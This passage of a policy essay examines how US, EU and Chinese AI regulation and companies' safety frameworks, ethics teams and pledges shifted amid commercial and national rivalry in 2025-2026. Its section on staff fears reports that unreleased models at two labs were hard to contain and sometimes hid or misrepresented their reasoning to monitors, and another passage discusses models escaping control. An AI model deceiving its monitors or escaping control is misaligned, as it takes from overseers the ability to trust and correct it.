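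The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only evaluative purpose it gives for the 30 days is deciding whether a model is covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, which houses the government's main AI testing body, is only consulted. Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons could still fall outside the framework.

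The signed order allowed a shorter period of access than an earlier draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

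The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had cited three people familiar with the framework as saying that it would not apply to open-weight models. Those models were less capable than the best American ones at the time. But the exemption would still apply if they caught up, because it would depend on how a developer releases a model and not on what the model can do.

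On 29 September Trump signed another voluntary accord with the heads of several AI companies, including leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026) reports his support for self-regulation that day alongside a pledge to preserve the American lead over China.

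| American measure | What developers must do | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Report on the largest models and share safety-test results | None |
| Trump's orders, January 2025 | Nothing new; the 2023 duty ends | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Nothing; they may offer up to 30 days' access | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing by law; they promise controls and audits | None |
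| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, subject to a court challenge |

### New names and remits for the testing institutes

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit on AI ethics, but most of its safety work survived. It kept its work on chemical, biological and cyber risks and on loss of control, and gained a team on criminal misuse.

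The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, assess both American and foreign AI systems, and guard against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The last task shows the influence of international competition, because it makes a testing body responsible for an industry's interests abroad.

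CAISI continued to test models from American companies. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluations before and after release, and developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model could help an attacker do if someone got round its refusals. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that it renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

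The number of companies willing to share their models was growing, but the institute was in poor shape to use them. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, records. By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed a White House campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

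ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer contact with the president could bring it more influence and money.

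Some of the centre's work still reaches the public. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Others can use it to test models, but it does not replace the centre's own results. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is testing less or testing as much as before without publishing the results.

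### The European Union delays some duties and enforces others

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as helping to choose job applicants or decide who receives a public benefit. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, deferred them by 16 months, which moves the date to December 2027. Data-protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, but they do not replace all the checks the Act would have required before anyone used such a system.

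Other parts of the Act still took effect on 2 August 2026, including transparency rules and the European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks such as loss of control. The EU thus began enforcing AI safety duties while postponing protections that mostly concern AI ethics.

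Fear of falling behind contributed to the delay. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China, and named regulation among the causes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the Act. Standards bodies had also not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so a short delay would have been reasonable even without foreign competition.

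### China regulates while it competes

A country can race to develop AI and still impose binding rules on it, as China has. It adopted rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, earlier than the EU or the United States Congress. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also protect personal information, take steps against discrimination and keep out content that threatens state power. In practice, a company needs official approval before it launches a major chatbot in China, which is a stricter requirement than any in Executive Order 14409.

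Economic ambition did soften these rules. A draft from April 2023 would have held providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. Under the final version, providers only have to take effective measures to improve that accuracy, and systems they do not offer to the public are exempt. The rules therefore do not cover a laboratory's internal research, where some of the most serious safety problems could first appear.

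Much of China's regulation serves censorship, which the Communist Party would want even without an AI race, so it is weak evidence that China puts safety first. But it shows that a government can impose burdens on its AI companies when it cares enough about the purpose. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, writes that Beijing judges leadership in AI by how deeply AI is built into public services and industry, with an emphasis on governing its use. A government with that goal may see dependable products as a way to compete.

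### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can also care about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a large lead partly for the sake of safety. He believes some country will soon build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage. In his view, an authoritarian state that got there first could use the technology to crush opposition at home and coerce other countries. A democracy that was well ahead could pause at the most dangerous stage, spend some months making its systems safe and still finish first, but if the two were level, neither would dare to stop. On this view, a rule that slows a democracy's laboratories today uses up time that they will need more later.

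The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more safety precautions. But the leader still has to choose to do so. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, shows how hard that choice could be. In a passage quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, White House officials worry that some AIs might go rogue, yet believe that they must keep developing more capable AI, "or they will catastrophically lose to China". A government that meant to use its lead for safety could write down in advance when it would slow down and who would decide, but Executive Order 14409 does neither.

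Chinese leaders who distrust the United States can also argue that they need a lead to be safe, and the two countries cannot both have one. Stafford and colleagues found that a modest lead over a hostile and capable rival may drive that rival to take greater risks. The argument for a lead also concerns when the most powerful systems are developed, so it gives little reason to weaken a rule on how a bank uses an ordinary AI system to assess loans.

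Someone could doubt that a lead would ever be used for safety and still reasonably prefer, on political grounds, that a democracy be the first to hold such power, because its courts and voters can restrain it. This argument is strongest if those restraints still work when the technology arrives, so democracies have reason to keep domestic oversight strong during the race.

### How talk of a race can create one

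In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. It encourages governments to think that they must win at any cost, makes cautious discussion look like weakness, and gives other countries a reason to start racing. A real race would create pressure to cut back on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Victory would also have dangers, since it could concentrate great power in the winner's hands. They recommended that governments and researchers present AI as a shared project for the common good.

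By 2025, the idea of a race with China to superintelligence had become common in Washington. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing such a race, and warned that American policies based on this belief could lead China to start one. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement about China's intentions in 2026.

How much talk of a race matters depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a stag hunt, a speech that convinces a rival it is in a race can push both countries into the unsafe outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, the incentives would remain even if every politician stopped talking about a race. The two papers are therefore more convincing about a race to superintelligence, which may depend on what each government believes about the other, than about the ordinary contest to sell chips and software,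 which would exist without the rhetoric.

Turbov also objects to the picture of two lone competitors, but on different grounds. An analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, found that they were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers. Rivalry has evidently not prevented governments from agreeing on what AI rules should achieve. But listing a priority in a policy document is much easier than enforcing it against a domestic industry, and the convergence does not explain why Washington and Brussels both relaxed binding duties at home.

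### Rivalry, lobbying and ideology

Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, suggests that rivalry and lobbying strengthen each other. Fear of foreign competitors leads a state to invest in AI, and its growing capability alarms other states, which then invest too. Visible harm creates public demand for regulation, but often only after a long delay, and by then the investment has built an industry with more money to lobby against it. This account is plausible, though it does not measure how strong each cause is. Reddy also agrees with the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, that every major power chose innovation over safety. That claim seems too broad, given China's approval process and the EU's new enforcement powers.

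Ideology explains parts of the American record better than competition does. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform's AI passage did not mention China. Deleting references to diversity and climate change from a voluntary guide would also do little to help an American laboratory overtake a Chinese one. These changes would probably have followed the change of government even without an AI race, although the language of dominance made them easier to present as national security measures.

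Lobbying probably shaped the details of Executive Order 14409 more than competition with China did. China's progress barely changed between late May and early June, yet the maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30 after industry officials pushed for a shorter one. BGR does not show that their pressure caused the cut. Companies also had a commercial reason to want one federal rule instead of many state ones, whatever happened abroad. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that invoking a race was not enough to persuade senators on this point.

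Rivalry better explains why the White House kept its system voluntary. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe officials as trying to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States would lose the technology race to Beijing. Rivalry may also help explain the exemption for open-weight models, since a strict American process would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Still, if rivalry were the only obstacle, officials should have been willing to accept a limit that China also accepted, but the order contains no offer to tighten its terms if China does the same.

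American policy also became somewhat stricter in 2026, while the contest with China continued. Reddy says governments became interested in overseeing models before release because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could exploit software flaws on its own. By September, senators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and Stan mentions no requirement that China adopt a similar power first.

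## How companies cut ethics teams and loosened safety pledges

Because American law places few duties on AI developers, much depends on how far companies restrain themselves. By 2020, several large technology companies had ethics teams to look for harm in their products. Over the next three years, most of the best-known teams lost their leaders or closed.

### Ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

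Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied how AI systems could discriminate against or otherwise harm people. In 2020, they and outside researchers wrote a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that these models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from text on the internet and could mislead readers by producing fluent text without understanding it.

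Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from the paper. She said she would remove the names if Google met certain conditions, and would otherwise agree on a date to leave. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias.

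Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It kept the team and put it under Marian Croak, a vice-president who took charge of several groups working on responsible AI.

Google already used language models in its search engine, so it had a commercial interest in what its staff published about them. Neither side in the dispute blamed competition with China, and ChatGPT would not launch for another two years. The dispute was partly about who could approve a paper, so it is weaker evidence of marginalisation than the closure of a team.

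Rumman Chowdhury led a group at Twitter that examined the company's own algorithms and published the results, even embarrassing ones. In 2021 the group found that Twitter's tool for cropping photographs slightly favoured white people over Black people, and women over men. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within days, including almost all of Chowdhury's group, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter announced no replacement for the group.

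Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft dismissed the remaining members in early 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that March. A separate Office of Responsible AI continued to write the company's AI rules, and Microsoft said it had also put more people on responsible AI work in its product teams.

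In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. It said that teams working on specific issues would continue the work. In November 2023, Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI group, whose main task was to build and launch products. Meta said they would still work on preventing harm.

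All three companies were cutting costs at the time, but that does not explain the size of the cuts to ethics staff. Microsoft was eliminating 10,000 jobs, fewer than one in twenty of its jobs, yet it dismissed everyone left on the Ethics and Society team.

Platformer obtained direct evidence of commercial competition at Microsoft, in a recording from the October 2022 reorganisation. In it, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. None of the three companies cited rivalry between nations as a reason for its cuts.

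### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, far more resources than most ethics teams ever had, and set a deadline of four years.

Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised fifth. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He left in August for Anthropic, a competitor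 Leike had already joined.

The shortage of computing power is stronger evidence of marginalisation than the end of the team, because OpenAI had promised a definite share.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a small Mission Alignment team, which had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and moved its members to other work. OpenAI called the change routine. The second closure is weak evidence of neglect, since the team's main job was not testing models or making them safe.

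Leike's complaint was about products, and therefore about customers and revenue. OpenAI has warned the US government about China when asking for lighter regulation, but it did not cite China when it dissolved these teams.

### How a safety framework works

Safety teams can lose arguments with product managers. A safety framework is meant to settle some of those arguments in advance, while nobody is under pressure to launch a particular model. It is a company's written policy for managing the most serious risks, and it usually has three parts:

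- **A capability threshold** describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do.
- **A test** helps the company judge whether a model has reached the threshold.
- **A required safeguard** is what the company must then have in place.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for this threshold include stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025.

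It is often hard to test how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

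According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and while it is still developing one with "Critical" capability. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

A framework also needs to specify what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguard is ready. Anthropic originally said, in 2023, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Without such a rule, a company can continue even if it misses its own requirement.

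### How a rival clause changes a framework

In a simple safety framework, the safeguards a company needs depend only on its own model. With a rival clause, they also depend on what other developers do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer of frontier models releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

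The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more system adds. If a competitor's model will already give anyone instructions for a weapon, strict controls on OpenAI's model would inconvenience its customers and do little to stop an attacker, who could use the other model.

But several developers could reason this way at once. If developers A and B each blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and C released a comparable model that blocked 40 per cent, A and B could both drop to 50 per cent and still be more protective than C. The least careful developer would then set the minimum standard for everyone. If C later fixed its model, A and B would be the less protective ones. OpenAI's four conditions do not cover when it would restore its old requirements.

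The clause lets a company be less careful when a rival is careless, much like the Conditionally Safe strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation. Real developers, unlike the simulated players, may misjudge what a competitor has done, which makes the strategy harder to follow.

Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. Critics could reasonably accept the clause and still object to dropping the test requirement, since that decision did not depend on what any rival had done.

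### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its framework and dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If one careful company stopped while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

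Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It said that ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the political climate was against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. One such requirement was to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible without help from national security agencies.

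Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than its new policy implies. Since October 2024, a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 rewrite moved this idea from the footnote into the policy's main reasoning.

Anthropic's new policy also has clauses about rivals, but they have the opposite effect to OpenAI's. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations.

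| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual position** | Required safeguards must be in place | Anthropic follows its own safety plan, with no general promise to pause |
| **What rivals' conduct changes** | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are strong enough if it is clearly ahead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards |
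| **If evidence about rivals is unclear** | The requirements stay | The promise to delay does not apply |
| **Who judges the evidence** | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The third row shows the most important practical difference. Companies keep much of their safety work secret, so evidence about rivals will often be unclear. In that case OpenAI would keep its safeguards in place, at least on paper, while Anthropic would be free to proceed. The condition that *all* leading rivals have strong safeguards is also hard to meet, since one careless company in any country would be enough to break it.

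Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

In place of its pledge to pause, Anthropic committed to more disclosure. It must publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It must also set public safety goals, which are not binding, and grade its own progress. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. It may well choose to pause, but outsiders cannot accuse it of breaking a promise if it does not.

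In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build, and did not believe its newest released model had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if Anthropic had reached a threshold without the safeguards. Under the February 2026 policy, reaching this threshold calls for better security, closer monitoring and an externally reviewed risk report. It calls for a delay only in the situations that depend on rivals.

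Commercial pressure contributed to the rewrite. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's closest competitors include two other American companies, OpenAI and Google, so the same pressure would have existed without any Chinese company.

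National rivalry had a less direct influence. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually make its rivals adopt similar safeguards, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic presented its decision as a response to that shift. An American law requiring such safeguards could have relieved much of the pressure from domestic competitors, but Washington had not passed one, partly for fear of falling behind China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that February over military use of its models, though its stated reasons for the rewrite concerned other developers.

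### What companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI had both made a firmer public promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they and 14 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The other signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The company pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold. The signatories also promised to make someone accountable for the framework, give it enough resources and explain publicly how they were applying it.

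The promise not to proceed contains no exception for what rivals do. Because the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, a company could argue that those thresholds may account for risks other developers have already created, but a reader in 2024 would have had little reason to expect that interpretation. In its policy, Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

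Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks in 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and did not finish its framework until August. Google had a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent.

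Some of the eight companies without a framework may not have been building frontier models. That would make the lack of one less worrying, but it would also mean their signatures added little to the agreement.

### How independent assessors scored the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failure can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

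Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would trigger a pause in development. The second omission is directly relevant to the Seoul promise. But the study graded only written policies, so a company with a vague policy and careful engineers would have scored worse than it deserved.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, also covers companies' conduct. Independent reviewers use public evidence and companies' own answers to grade them in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The index found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Anthropic came first with 2.67, a C+, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

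In July 2026, Anthropic again ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a score of 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Three of the nine companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek of China (0.47) and Mistral of France (0.33). No company received an A in any area. The index also ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. In the overall ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

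Anthropic's overall score barely changed between the two editions, although it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Better disclosure may have offset the weaker promise, or the loss of one commitment may have little effect on a broad average. The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for checking whether they kept the promises they made in Seoul.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies dispute its method. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add safety controls suited to their needs (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a fair point about customers who want such controls, but it is less reassuring about customers who would remove them.

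The three failing companies come from three different political systems, including the one with the strictest AI law, so a company's nationality seems a poor predictor of how careful it is. One American company got the highest score, and another failed. If national rivalry were the main influence on company safety, American companies facing the same Chinese competition should have been more alike. The reviewers did note that several of them had moved in the same direction in one area, by dropping bans on military work, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

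### The race to the top

Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier by arguing that competition can improve safety. In a "race to the top", a company shows that careful development can be profitable, and competitors copy its safeguards to win customers, recruits and governments' trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build and test it. On that premise, if many companies can build powerful AI anyway, a careful one may do more good by taking part than by staying out.

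There is some evidence for this. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU now expect leading developers to publish frameworks. Legal duties are the most durable result, because competitors cannot abandon them when the market changes.

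Anthropic probably cannot take all the credit. METR, under an earlier name, was promoting such policies in 2023, and the British government asked companies for theirs before that year's summit at Bletchley. The Californian law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks if they publish their reasons, so a company can reduce its own legal duty.

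The argument tends to omit that a careful company at the frontier is also one more competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with maximum enmity and a capability range of 1, going from two uninformed teams to three lowers everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.33. The model leaves out imitation and new laws, so it cannot refute the argument, but it shows how large a loss of safety those benefits would have to outweigh.

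Companies can also copy each other's retreats from safety pledges. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. OpenAI had introduced its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, though no public evidence shows that one led to the other.

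### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the most prominent attack on this defence on 18 November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

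More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Rumman Chowdhury, whose ethics group Musk had cut at Twitter, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that supporters of the fastest possible AI development signed too. People who disagree this much must have had different reasons for objecting to Anthropic, and some of them run AI companies themselves, so the number of signatures is less informative than the charges.

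The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is well founded, since the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to accept, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. Whether the charge of racing is fair depends on whether taking part makes the outcome safer, which is disputed. A company can rank first in a safety index and still be unsafe, especially if the top grade is a C+.

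In response to such criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants safety to be "something on which AI companies compete" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety, joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

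The sale raised more than $81 billion. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics think shareholders will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of profit. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This was the first sign against the critics' view, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if a delay meant losing a major product.

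### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their company's strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them.

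Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the company. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escaped control during the company's own research. A framework that requires most safeguards only before release would do little to prevent such an escape.

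Staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the tests they described, but similar accounts from two competing companies deserve some weight.

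The employees were describing a commercial motive. National rivalry appears more clearly in executives' reasons for continuing to develop AI at all. In the essay announcing the November delay, Amodei called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Despite his concern about foreign competition, Anthropic slowed down for six weeks.

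## How military demand overrides ethical limits

Some AI companies also limit what their customers may do with their models. Armed forces are unusual customers because the government behind them, besides taking its business elsewhere, can try to shut a supplier out of other contracts or even compel it to sell. Rivalry between nations is also more obvious here than in the closure of ethics teams, since armies buy AI to be stronger than foreign ones.

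### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. After the work became public in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles listing uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

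In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But Maven continued with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, and by 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google deleted its list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. They also said AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law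 and human rights, but it rules out no particular use.

Unlike the companies that closed ethics teams, Google thus gave national rivalry as a reason for dropping an ethical limit. Rivalry may not have been the main reason, because Google had wanted defence work for years. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI won new Pentagon AI deals in July 2025. Rivalry also explains only part of the change, because a democracy can compete with China without using surveillance that violates international norms.

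### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

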